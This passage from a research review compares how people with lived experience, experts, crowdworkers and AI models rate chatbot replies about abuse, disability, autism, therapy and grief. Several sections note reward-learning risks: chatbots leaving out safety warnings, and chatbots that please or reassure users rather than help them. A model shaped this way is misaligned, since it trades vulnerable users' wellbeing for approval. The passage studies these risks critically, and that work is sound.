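In this study, the four American AI models gave the ableist comments an average of 8.56 for ableism, well above disabled people in either country, while the four models built in India averaged 6.10. The American models also rated toxicity higher than disabled Americans did, whereas three of the four American models in the first study had rated it lower. The second study used newer versions of the models, fewer comments and a slightly different scale, so the reason for the change is unclear. It also had no non-disabled comparison group, so we can't tell whether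 the newer models still resembled non-disabled people. The finding that AI models judge toxicity much as non-disabled people do therefore applies to particular models from 2024.

Seven of the eight models did not significantly change their ableism ratings when told that the disabled person was in India. Adding this label, like giving GPT-4o mini demographic profiles, did little to reproduce the judgments of the people described.

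### From spotting offence to judging support

The participants in these studies judged whether a text was offensive, sexist, unsafe or ableist. Someone rating AI responses to a person in trouble usually has to decide which of two polite replies would help more. A rater who is good at noticing insults may not be good at making that choice. The studies also didn't test whether raters who share an author's background are better at reading the author's emotions.

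The results on ableism seem the most likely to carry over to AI responses, because many of the remarks that disabled people objected to were meant to be supportive. A chatbot could easily tell a user with ADHD that they are a superhero, or praise a wheelchair user for staying positive. Non-disabled raters might score such a reply highly for its warmth, and a reward model would then learn to do the same. Disabled American raters would probably mark it down for its tone, while some disabled Indian raters would like it.

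The same results are weaker evidence about whether a reply makes someone feel understood, and almost no evidence about its actionability. Suppose a man who has just started using a wheelchair asks how to get back to work. One reply explains how to request changes to his workplace, and another suggests looking for a job he can do from home. Almost anyone would give both a low score for ableism, since neither is offensive. To choose between them, a rater would need to know how employers respond to such requests and what the man can manage now, and no rater in these studies had to make that kind of judgment.

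## Studies in which people with lived experience rate AI responses

The most direct test would have people with and without experience of a situation rate the same AI responses to it. Several research teams have collected ratings from people with lived experience, who often liked responses in which specialists found serious faults. But hardly any of the teams also asked lay people without the experience, so it is usually unclear whether the raters' experience explains their ratings or whether most people would have given similar ones.

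### Abuse survivors and technical experts

In a study of partner abuse carried out through phones and accounts, Prakash and colleagues collected answers from two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots for people facing partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, checked 268 answers against guidance from survivors' organisations and other authoritative sources. They found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe to some degree. For example, the chatbots suggested a VPN to people whose phones might already contain spyware. A VPN hides a user's internet address but can't stop spyware. Many of the answers they called unsafe left out a warning. An answer might explain how to remove a tracking app without mentioning that the abuser could notice and become more dangerous.

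The 114 survivors rated the four chatbots' answers to 45 questions. Three or four survivors rated each of the 180 answers, for a total of 570 ratings. They rated Aimee best, with averages of 2.35 out of 3 for confidence in following the advice and 0.83 for difficulty, and Ruth worst, with 1.98 and 1.28. Yet the experts had judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, a higher share than for any other chatbot.

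Aimee's lead over GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, but survivors didn't mark it down for being the least safe chatbot. One possible reason is that advice is easier to follow when it leaves out precautions. If so, a developer that fitted a reward model only to survivors' ratings of actionability could end up training a chatbot to leave precautions out. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a research review, similarly reports that replies rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential to cause harm.

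Prakash and colleagues also checked whether survivors gave higher ratings to answers that the experts considered perfect. They found no significant difference, but only 22 of the answers in this comparison were perfect. The researchers grouped the answers by chatbot and by whether they were perfect, which made eight groups and 28 pairs to compare, and the group of perfect answers from Aimee contained only two. Such a test could easily miss a moderate difference. Even if there is no difference, the experts and the survivors could both be right, because an answer can be accurate, complete and safe and still require a second phone that the survivor can't afford.

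The survivors' comments contain knowledge that their scores don't capture. The survey didn't ask about safety, but they raised the fear of escalation 72 times. One survivor, reading advice to get her own phone plan, wrote that her spouse paid the bills and that the change "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". The experts had found 80 answers that lacked a warning about this danger. This supports Wylie's argument that people in a situation have evidence about how events unfold. A developer that collected only scores or preference labels would have missed most of this evidence.

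Survivors and experts sometimes objected to the same advice for different reasons. All four chatbots suggested radio-frequency detectors for finding hidden devices. Experts marked this down because the detectors mostly don't work, while survivors complained that they were expensive and hard to use. A cheap, simple detector would resolve the survivors' objections, but recommending it would still be bad advice if it didn't work.

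Survivors also described answers as overwhelming in 71 comments, 41 of them about Ruth, which began every answer with a standard preamble. One of Ruth's answers was 692 words long. People who have never been abused might find that length just as overwhelming, in which case a developer could learn this from any group of raters. Fear of escalation seems more likely to depend on experience, but Prakash and colleagues did not include raters who had never been abused, so they could not check either guess.

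Survivors' ratings had low agreement, with an ICC below 0.4, which limits how much they can show about a single answer. If the ICC for one rater were 0.4, the ICC for the average of three raters would be 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67. About a third of the variation in the answers' average ratings would still come from the raters and from noise. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in the survivors' circumstances. For example, a woman who has left her partner may be able to change her passwords more freely than one who still lives with him, and the average of their ratings would not describe either woman's position.

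The survivors also only predicted whether they could follow the advice. Nobody has checked whether people are better able to follow answers with high ratings for actionability.

### Autistic workers and a job coach

In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic adults brought their own problems with communication at work to two online advisers. The participants believed both were chatbots, but one was a graduate student with three years of work experience who had consulted a specialist about how to support a neurodivergent colleague. The other was a version of GPT-4. Each participant talked to both advisers twice, for up to ten minutes at a time, and rated them after each conversation.

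| Average rating (1–7) | GPT-4 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful the responses were | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well the adviser understood the participant | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Whether the participant would use it again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| How dependable it seemed | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. At first GPT-4 wrote longer replies than the student and answered slightly faster, so the researchers matched its length and speed to the student's for the last five participants. GPT-4 still received higher ratings.

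Participants most often praised GPT-4's numbered lists and clear layout, and several liked its polite tone. As Jang and colleagues point out, much of this has little to do with the quality of the advice. The student often asked follow-up questions before answering, which put seven participants off. GPT-4 tended to guess the missing details and answer immediately. Most participants felt that GPT-4 understood them better, but two objected strongly to its guesses.

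Afterwards, a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students read the conversations. She often found GPT-4's advice similar to her own, and she called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute "perfect". But she thought some of the advice could mislead the participants. GPT-4 told people to be approachable without explaining how, although it can be difficult for an autistic person to make eye contact or know what "approachable" means. It encouraged people to embrace their unique qualities, which she said had caused problems for many autistic people in the past. It also tended to assume supervisors would respond well, so a user whose supervisor refused a request would be unprepared.

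The participants and the counsellor were partly judging different things. Participants are the ones who can say whether GPT-4 made them feel understood, and the counsellor's objections don't show that they were mistaken. But they also disagreed about whether people could act on the advice. Participants found it clear, while the counsellor expected many autistic people to struggle to apply it. Researchers would have to follow people back to work and see what happened when they tried the advice to find out who was right.

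The study is weak evidence about raters with lived experience in general. The participants were support seekers rating answers to their own questions, so the results don't show how autistic onlookers would judge answers to someone else. The study had only 11 participants and one counsellor, and its human adviser was not an expert. No non-autistic people took part, so it couldn't test whether autistic and non-autistic raters would judge the two advisers differently, as the double empathy problem implies. Non-autistic people might also have preferred the numbered lists.

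Jang and colleagues ask whether an AI adviser should serve the interests of the disabled person or "the normative social good". A job coach usually has to help clients fit into a workplace as it is, which can mean hiding autistic traits. The participants wanted an adviser that understood their perspective and could help them understand the workplace. If a developer lets coaches decide which replies are good, the chatbot will probably learn to encourage more conformity than if autistic users decide.

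However, autistic people don't all want the same advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models change their advice when a user mentions being autistic. They wrote scenarios based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. In one scenario, a user who is tired after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The researchers collected 345,000 responses from six models to questions with and without a mention of autism. When the user mentioned autism, the models more often advised against going to social events, confronting people, trying new things and pursuing romance.

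Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic people about these findings. Some thought the cautious advice was affirming, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from having a social life. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic people's accounts of using ChatGPT, some users said they went from feeling defective to feeling understood when the chatbot put their way of thinking into words. A reply that treats a user's autism as the explanation for what they want could therefore please one autistic rater and insult another.

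Preference labels would also be a poor way to detect this kind of stereotyping, whoever the raters were. Telling one exhausted person to go home and rest is reasonable. The bias appears only when a model gives that advice more often to autistic users than to others who ask the same question, and a rater who sees one exchange at a time cannot notice this. The interviewees could object to the pattern because the researchers had already measured it.

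### Raters who have had therapy

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, did include lay raters with and without a relevant experience, though that experience was having had therapy. They took 90 questions from a public website where therapists answer mental health questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 lay raters did not know that AI had written any of the answers. Each rated both answers to three questions for clarity, support, respect and other qualities, and on average they rated the AI answers higher than the therapists' on every quality.

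The researchers then looked for characteristics that predicted how much a rater favoured the AI answer. They measured this by subtracting the rating of the therapist's answer from the rating of the AI's answer in each pair. The table shows their estimates for ChatGPT, converted to odds ratios, with the 44 raters who had never had therapy as the comparison group. A ratio below 1 means that raters with that much therapy favoured ChatGPT's answers less strongly than the comparison group did.

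| Time in therapy | Raters | Odds ratio for favouring ChatGPT | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 34 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 1–5 years | 48 | 0.44 | 0.052 |
| 5–10 years | 15 | 0.34 | 0.083 |
| Over 10 years | 9 | 0.33 | 0.147 |

If 60% of raters who had never had therapy scored ChatGPT's answer above the therapist's, an odds ratio of 0.22 would imply that about 25% of otherwise similar raters with less than a year of therapy did so. An effect this large could reverse a preference label. The other three odds ratios are in the same direction, but none reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

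The pattern did not hold for the other models. Raters with less than a year of therapy favoured Gemini's answers about as much as raters without therapy did, with an odds ratio of roughly 1.3. Raters with more than ten years of therapy seemed to favour Llama's answers much more, with an odds ratio of about 4.3, but there were only nine of them, so one or two unusual people could have produced this result.

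It isn't clear why therapy would put people off ChatGPT's answers but not Gemini's. People who have had therapy might recognise and prefer a therapist's way of writing, although raters who correctly identified the AI's answer did not rate the answers significantly differently from those who couldn't. Another possible explanation is length, since ChatGPT wrote the longest answers and people who have recently started therapy may be used to a therapist who says less. Wang and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

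Having had therapy is also a poor substitute for having lived through the situation in the question. The questions covered more than 30 topics, including depression, anxiety and relationships. A rater may have had therapy for panic attacks but know nothing about divorce, or have been divorced without ever seeing a therapist. Wang and colleagues therefore show that a rater's history can matter to how they judge AI responses, but they do not show whether experience of the problem itself matters.

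### People who rate responses to their own past

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) matched raters to situations much more closely. They surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and excluded anyone who was still going through it. They turned each person's answers into a short case description, written as if the person had just arrived at a clinic. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each responded to every description with suggested immediate actions, a supportive message and questions to ask next. Of the participants, 111 returned to rate one model's response to their own case.

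On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave the responses 3.94 for relevance and 3.85 for empathy. 86.5% agreed with the suggested actions, but only 70.6% said the response would have made them feel understood and supported. Some described the responses as generic or "robotic". A rater can evidently agree with a chatbot's advice without feeling understood, so a single label for the better response would not show whether the rater cared about the advice or about feeling understood.

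The share who would have felt understood was lowest for suicidality or self-harm, at 64%, compared with 74% for partner violence and 76% for substance misuse. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

These results are harder to interpret because participants rated the accuracy of the case descriptions at only 3.16 out of 5. The researchers had changed details to protect people's identities and edited the style with GPT-4's help. Someone who said they would not have felt understood may have meant that the description was wrong about their life, in which case the model lacked the information it needed to understand them.

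The participants also had to judge how a message would have felt in the past, which the hot–cold empathy gap makes difficult. A calm list of suggestions may look more helpful years later than it would have at the time. Their ratings lie somewhere between a support seeker's and an onlooker's, because they had experienced the situation but were no longer in it or waiting for a reply.

The same difficulty arises where Vowels and colleagues used the participants' own judgments as the standard. Participants had rated the highest level of risk they had faced, from none to high. GPT-4's ratings of the cases matched theirs 84% of the time, and Claude's 81%. If a woman has come to remember a violent relationship as less dangerous than it was, a model that correctly rates the risk as high will be counted as wrong.

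Only the participants rated the responses, and they had no response from a human to compare them with. The study therefore cannot show whether 70.6% is a good result, or whether people who had never been suicidal would have predicted the same figure.

### Experience compared with expertise

Most of these studies compare people with lived experience with professionals, if they compare them with anyone.

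| Study | Raters with experience | Comparison group | Can it isolate the effect of lived experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 114 survivors of abuse, rating answers to other people | Two researchers, who rated different qualities | No |
| Jang and colleagues | 11 autistic workers, rating answers to themselves | One counsellor | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 106 people who had had therapy | 44 people who had not, and 23 therapists | Only for therapy, not for the problem in the question |
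| Vowels and colleagues | 111 people, rating responses to their own past | None | No |

The experts in the abuse study had not been abused, and they also knew far more about spyware than most people do. If they and the survivors disagree, the cause could be the survivors' experience or the experts' training. Adding a group of people with neither the experience nor the training would help to separate these causes. Suppose survivors call 30% of answers overwhelming. If people who have never been abused also find 30% overwhelming, the answers are simply too long. If they find only 10% overwhelming, survivors notice or need something that other people don't, and a developer would have to recruit survivors to find out about it.

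Comparing raters with and without lived experience is of little use unless both groups judge the same responses. In *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024), LGBTQ+ participants who had used chatbots for mental health support said the suggestions were too generic to help with discrimination, while straight participants found generic suggestions useful. The groups may have had different standards, but they had also gone to the chatbots with different problems. General advice about sleep and exercise may work better for ordinary stress than for a family that refuses to accept a gay son, and a straight rater might recognize that just as well.

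A study would also need about 175 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is about the size of the gap between people who had previously been unemployed and people who never had in the experiment by Ruttan and colleagues. The therapy study, the largest of the four, had only 44 raters who had never had therapy.

The gap in the evidence is partly due to whom researchers usually ask. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (2025) says that much of the research on mental health chatbots has relied on professionals to evaluate them, and argues that people who use health services should rate conversations too. The review *Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2025) found only two studies that examined users' experiences and views, and the participants in one were seven trainee counsellors and psychotherapists.

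### Bereavement, serious illness and job loss

No published study seems to have asked bereaved people to rate AI replies about bereavement, let alone compared their ratings with those of people who have never been bereaved. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the treatments that AI models suggest for mental health problems, and it included replies about ordinary, uncomplicated bereavement. Many of these replies suggested support groups, and some also mentioned a therapy for complicated grief, which stays severe for a long time. A clinician can say whether that therapy suits someone whose husband died a month ago, but a widow might also notice that the reply makes her grief sound like an illness.

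Seriously ill people have rated AI responses more often, but no study seems to have compared their ratings with those of healthy people for the same responses. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as more empathetic and more useful than answers from a panel of experts. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that includes the study, the 64 patients didn't know who had written each answer, and the average empathy ratings were 4.18 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 2.70 for the physicians. But the questions came from several branches of medicine, including surgery and paediatrics, so many of the patients may have had no experience of the condition in the question.

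By contrast, patients preferred psychiatrists to chatbots when they knew who was answering. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 people in treatment for mental disorders put their own questions to psychiatrists, pharmacists, ChatGPT and a Croatian chatbot in October 2023. They were most satisfied with the psychiatrists and rated the psychiatrists' information about their disorder 4.67 out of 5. They may have been rating the relationship as well as the answer. Both studies used older models, and current chatbots might do better.

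Patients and specialists can also agree. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, both patients and physicians most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last among four sources of information, although individual physicians agreed little with one another. But ranking a strong AI model above a page of search results is fairly easy. The groups might disagree about two good replies, which raters usually compare when a developer is improving a chatbot.

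Cancer researchers have studied people with and without lived experience of the disease, but separately. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, survivors complained that chatbots lacked empathy and dealt only with physical symptoms. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* notes that some earlier researchers had given hypothetical scenarios to people without a cancer diagnosis. Such results aren't comparable, because the participants used different chatbots and answered different questions. Researchers could have tested whether people years past treatment judge replies more like newly diagnosed patients or more like people who have never had cancer by showing all three groups the same replies.

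*Project Riley* (2025) tested AI responses to job loss without recruiting people who were unemployed. The developers built a chatbot that reasons about emotions and told 17 testers to talk to it about five topics, including losing a job or being unemployed, and then fill in a questionnaire about its responses. A tester with a steady salary can type that they have just been laid off and judge whether the reply sounds kind. But because they don't need help paying rent or claiming benefits, they may not notice if the reply leaves these out.

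## Ratings by the person seeking support and by onlookers

Someone who has just lost a job and asks a chatbot for support is the natural judge of whether the reply made them feel helped. Researchers can also use that person's rating to test other raters, by comparing it with their ratings of the same reply. Onlookers often do badly on such tests. Communication experts agreed well with one another but hardly at all with support seekers, and people who shared an author's age group, gender and race read the author's emotions only slightly better than people who didn't. None of the researchers behind these results chose raters who had been through the same event as the seeker.

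### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the seeker

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and AI models judged 200 text conversations in which a human tried to support someone with a personal trouble. The three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three were among the paper's authors. The crowdworkers came from online work platforms and had little or no training in the task. Most comparisons used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the AI model.

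In 50 of the conversations, the support seekers had also given ratings. Each had recorded a message about a complex situation in their life, received a written reply from a stranger, and rated from 1 to 7 how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Onlookers predicted how the reply would make the seeker feel, using the same six feelings. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which here counts a three-point gap between ratings nine times as much as a one-point gap.

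| Ratings compared, on the six questions about the seeker's feelings | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Experts and the AI model | 0.45 to 0.63 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Crowdworkers and the AI model | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Crowdworkers and seekers | 0.33 (median) |
| Experts and seekers | 0.11 (median) |

The experts' ratings matched the seekers' ratings little better than chance. The crowdworkers' ratings matched them better, but still poorly. The size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain because there were only 50 conversations and the six questions overlap heavily.

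Part of that lead may come from how each group used the scale. The seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, perhaps out of politeness to a stranger who had taken the time to write. Crowdworkers were generous too. Across all four sets of conversations, they gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues warn that this could make seekers and crowdworkers look more alike than they are.

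Weighted kappa is lower when two raters score at different levels, even if they rank the replies identically. Suppose seekers give equal numbers of 5s, 6s and 7s, and an expert scores every reply two points lower. The weighted kappa is only 0.25, although the expert has put the replies in the same order as the seekers. A crowdworker who also gives equal numbers of 5s, 6s and 7s, but whose scores have a correlation of only 0.33 with the seekers', gets a kappa of 0.33. The expert would be a much better rater for preference labels, because only the order matters. We can't tell from the reported kappas whether the real experts were like this one. Each seeker also rated only one reply, so the study doesn't show which of two replies they would have preferred.

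Still, Harding's point about shared values implies that the experts' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they were right about the seekers. The researchers wrote one of the four sets of questions themselves, and it treats unsolicited advice as a fault. In their instructions to the AI model, they describe a 52-year-old who lost a job that day. The supporter says that 52 is still young and asks whether the person has looked into unemployment benefit. The researchers criticise this reply for rushing into reassurance and problem-solving. Three experts who hold that view will all mark the reply down, but a seeker might have been glad of the question about benefits.

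The AI model agreed with the experts for a similar reason. The researchers had given it the experts' guidance and three examples that the experts had scored, so it had partly learned their view. The researchers did not report how closely its ratings matched the seekers' ratings.

High agreement can even make a rater pool less useful. Suppose that each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the seekers' scores. If a developer averages k raters whose scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, the correlation between the average and the seekers' scores is

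0.3 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

| Raters averaged | Raters who agree little (ρ = 0.2) | Raters who agree well (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Individual raters in the two pools are equally accurate. Raters in the low-agreement pool make different mistakes, so averaging their ratings mostly cancels the errors. Raters in the high-agreement pool tend to make the same mistakes, which remain after averaging. A developer that drops every rater who disagrees with the majority could therefore get labels that are more consistent but further from what seekers think.

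Disagreement among raters is useful only if each has noticed something about the seeker, and some of the crowdworkers' disagreement looks more like careless reading. One supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's emotions. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. Software played the person seeking support in that set of conversations, so no real seeker could say who was right.

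The experts agreed most about features that are easy to identify in the text, such as whether a reply gives practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77) or explores the seeker's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the seeker (0.29). Experts therefore seem well suited to checking what a reply contains, but less suited to predicting how it will feel to the person who receives it.

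### Raters who resemble the author

A rater who misreads what a seeker feels will probably struggle to judge which reply suits that seeker. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people read the emotions of authors like themselves more accurately. They recruited 123 American social media users, who supplied 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. For each post, six other people tried to identify the author's emotions. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five AI models did the same task. The table shows how well the majority vote in each group matched the authors' own answers, averaged across the emotions.

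| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same age group, gender and race as the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Different on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The matched annotators' advantage was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it came mainly from finding more of the emotions that authors had marked. The AI models led for the same reason. They found half of the authors' emotions, while the matched annotators found under a third, but the models were right no more often when they named an emotion.

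All three groups missed many of the emotions that the posts' authors had marked. For at least half of the posts in the comparison, the majority vote of the unmatched annotators included none of the author's emotions. Combining the emotions into seven broad categories raised the scores, but only to 0.47 for the matched annotators and 0.45 for the unmatched ones, so the errors were not just confusions between similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

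Some posts don't show what their author felt. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have worked out from the text. The authors' labels are also an imperfect standard. The posts could be up to a year old when the authors labelled them, so they may no longer have felt the emotion. Li and colleagues thought that 9.2% of the labels clearly didn't fit the post, but kept them because nobody except the author can check what the author felt.

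The matched annotators equalled or beat the AI models on grief, sadness and curiosity. People often seek support for grief and sadness, so this is some reason not to replace human raters with AI models for those emotions. But grief was probably rare in these posts, so the result for grief may depend on a small number of them. The human annotators agreed unanimously about grief on 87% of the posts, presumably mostly because it was absent.

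The study matched annotators to writers by demographics, so it is only indirect evidence about lived experience. An annotator matched to a woman writing about her father's death may not have lost a parent. Shared experience may also work differently from shared demographics, since familiarity with a speaker's experience was associated with lower accuracy in the video studies by Israelashvili and colleagues.

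Reading emotions is also a different skill from choosing replies. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics. At each turn, they marked how they felt and compared three replies: the chatbot's original, an AI reply that took account of their preferences, and one they wrote themselves. Eleven AI models then tried to predict their answers. The models differed little in how well they named the participants' emotions, but much more in how well they predicted which reply a participant preferred. The best at predicting preferences, Claude Opus 4.7, was right in 64.6% of comparisons, and three models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The AI models' lead in the study of social media posts therefore doesn't show that they can replace a support seeker in choosing replies.

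Three human annotators also tried to predict the participants' answers in seven of these conversations. They picked the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time. Lubrano and colleagues checked whether annotators did better with participants who resembled them. With two annotators, sharing the participant's gender seemed to help. It had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted. The third annotator, a man, was about as accurate as the others even though most of the participants he judged were women. Adding his results cut the correlation to 0.40, which was no longer statistically significant.

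Shared education still had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, just above the threshold for significance. But the researchers tested many traits on only 21 pairs of annotator and conversation, so one result of that size is not surprising. They describe the episode as a warning against reading much into small matching studies. The same warning applies to a developer that tries out two bereaved raters and finds them excellent. The researchers had asked participants about recent major life changes and traumatic events but left these out of the matching analysis.

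### Raters who imagine being the seeker

If people with the right experience are hard to find, a developer might ask other raters to imagine having it. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing AI models' empathy over long conversations, describes a small pilot of this approach. Annotators studied a card describing a person's character, main worry and state of mind until they could answer as that person. They then read a conversation and judged, in the first person, whether each reply would make them feel understood and supported.

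The annotators disagreed substantially, mainly because they couldn't reliably adopt unfamiliar personas. They had particular trouble with people whose lives they knew little about, such as someone with a rare disease or an elite climber, and with extreme dispositions such as profound self-loathing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the annotators' ratings turned into role-play based on stereotypes. Individual annotators' judgments also drifted over time.

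This fits Paul's argument that people can't learn what some experiences are like by reading about them. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper gives neither the number of annotators nor their scores. The personas weren't real people who could say how the replies felt, so the pilot shows that the annotators disagreed but not how wrong they were. The pilot also didn't include people who had a rare disease. They might have disagreed just as much, since, as the researchers point out, the same reply can comfort one person and seem patronising to another.

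Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable labels would have to come from users who match each persona, and that recruiting enough of them is rarely realistic. Elite climbers with a particular temperament probably are too hard to recruit, but people who have lost a job or a parent are much easier to find, and a developer could start with situations like theirs.

### Is the seeker right?

The case for using the seeker's rating is strongest when the question is how a reply felt. One of the conversations Kumar and colleagues used includes a Reddit post by someone whose grandfather had died and who felt nothing. A stranger replied that they had felt the same when their own grandfather died, but that "it caught up with me eventually". The poster might have been relieved that someone else had reacted that way, or alarmed by the suggestion that grief would come later. An expert can see that the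 reply shares a personal experience, and a rater who has lost a grandparent can say how they would have taken it, but only the poster knows how it felt to them.

Even on this question, one rating from a seeker is a rough measurement. When nearly everyone gives a 5, 6 or 7, the scores barely distinguish the best replies from the rest. Asking seekers to choose between two replies would avoid this problem, but their choices may not be stable. In the AttuneBench pilot, the third annotator had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched his own earlier preferences in 60% of comparisons, slightly less than the 64% he matched for other people. He also did not reproduce his rating of how well the conversation had suited him. This is one man and one conversation, but it suggests that researchers should measure how consistent seekers' own judgements are before criticising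 onlookers for disagreeing with them.

A more serious objection is that people may like a reply that does them no good, such as one that simply takes their side. Onlookers might not correct for this, since lay raters often fail to notice when a reply does so. Seekers also can't mark a reply down for leaving out something they have never heard of. A man who has just lost his job may give a high rating to a kind reply that doesn't mention the deadline for claiming benefits, then rate it much lower after he misses the deadline.

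Zhang and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences can favour immediate comfort over longer-term help. In their tests, several mid-ranked models kept reassuring the user without helping them move forward. But AI models played the users and judged the conversations, so the tests don't show that real people would have been worse off.

People may also like a single reply but tire of similar ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by AI models and by people to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Independent raters found the AI replies more empathic, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Yet between 88% and 92% of each model's replies, compared with 61% of the human ones, followed the same pattern of paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's feelings, then moving on to advice or information. A rater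 who sees this pattern once may find it attentive, but someone who writes to a chatbot every night after a bereavement will see it dozens of times and may come to feel that the chatbot would have said much the same to anyone. The study did not ask the people who had written the posts to rate the replies, so its results can't show whether they liked the replies even the first time.

Asking for the rating a week later would solve some of these problems and create others. By then, the man who lost his job would know whether the advice worked, but he may have forgotten how frightened he was and so underrate a reply that only calmed him down. The earlier rating is better evidence of whether he felt understood, and the later one is better evidence of whether the advice helped. If a reply scores well at first and badly a week later, a developer that trained only on the first rating would be teaching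 its chatbot to please people even when doing so harms them.

### How to test matching by event

Researchers could test whether experience of an event helps onlookers predict what seekers want. They would need seekers in real trouble, for example 200 people who had lost a job in the past month and 200 who had recently been widowed. Each seeker would write to a chatbot, receive two replies and choose the one that helped more, then choose again a week later. The raters would be people who had lost a job but never a spouse, and people who had lost a spouse but never a job, with a similar mix of ages, genders and races in both groups. Every rater would predict the choices of both the seekers who had lost a job and those who had been widowed.

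Both groups need to judge both events because one group might contain better raters overall. If experience of the event itself helps, each group should do better on its own event, as in these invented results.

| Raters | Correct about job loss | Correct about widowhood |
|---|---|---|
| Have lost a job, never widowed | 65% | 60% |
| Have been widowed, never lost a job | 60% | 65% |

If the widowed raters scored 65% on both, they would be more perceptive or more careful in general, and a developer could look for that quality directly. If each group did worse on its own event, the result would match the video studies, and raters may have been projecting their own experience onto the seeker. A third group with neither experience would show whether having been through any hardship helps.

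The raters should predict which reply the seeker would choose, as well as name the seeker's emotions, because in the study of new mothers, the women whose responses felt more empathic were no better at reading feelings. The researchers could also ask half the raters which reply they would want for themselves. If those answers matched the seekers' choices better than the predictions did, developers should stop asking raters with lived experience to guess what someone else would like.

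Such a study would need about 1,470 independent choices from each group for each event to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% correct. If every rater judged 20 messages about each event, each group would need at least 74 raters, and in practice more, because choices by the same rater or about the same seeker are not independent.

Asking seekers to choose a second time would show how accurately anyone could be expected to predict their choices. If seekers pick the same reply again only 75% of the time, an onlooker who picks the seeker's preferred reply 65% of the time is doing nearly as well as the seekers.

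## Clinicians as raters: current practice, strengths and disagreement

AI developers mostly turn to clinicians when they want expert judgments of responses about health or distress. Clinicians notice some faults that lay raters tend to miss, but they can disagree as much as untrained people do about whether a reply is good. They agree well mainly when someone has already decided what a good reply must contain.

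### Who supplies labels and who gives advice

The 262 physicians behind OpenAI's HealthBench came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Many of them probably had no special training in mental health. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, complain that only a few HealthBench cases concerned mental health and that clinicians from other fields scored most of those. A team with some of the same members later counted the cases in *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They used an AI model to screen all 5,000 conversations, had clinicians check the selection, and found 610 about mental health, or 12.2%. That is more than a few, but the count doesn't show who scored them.

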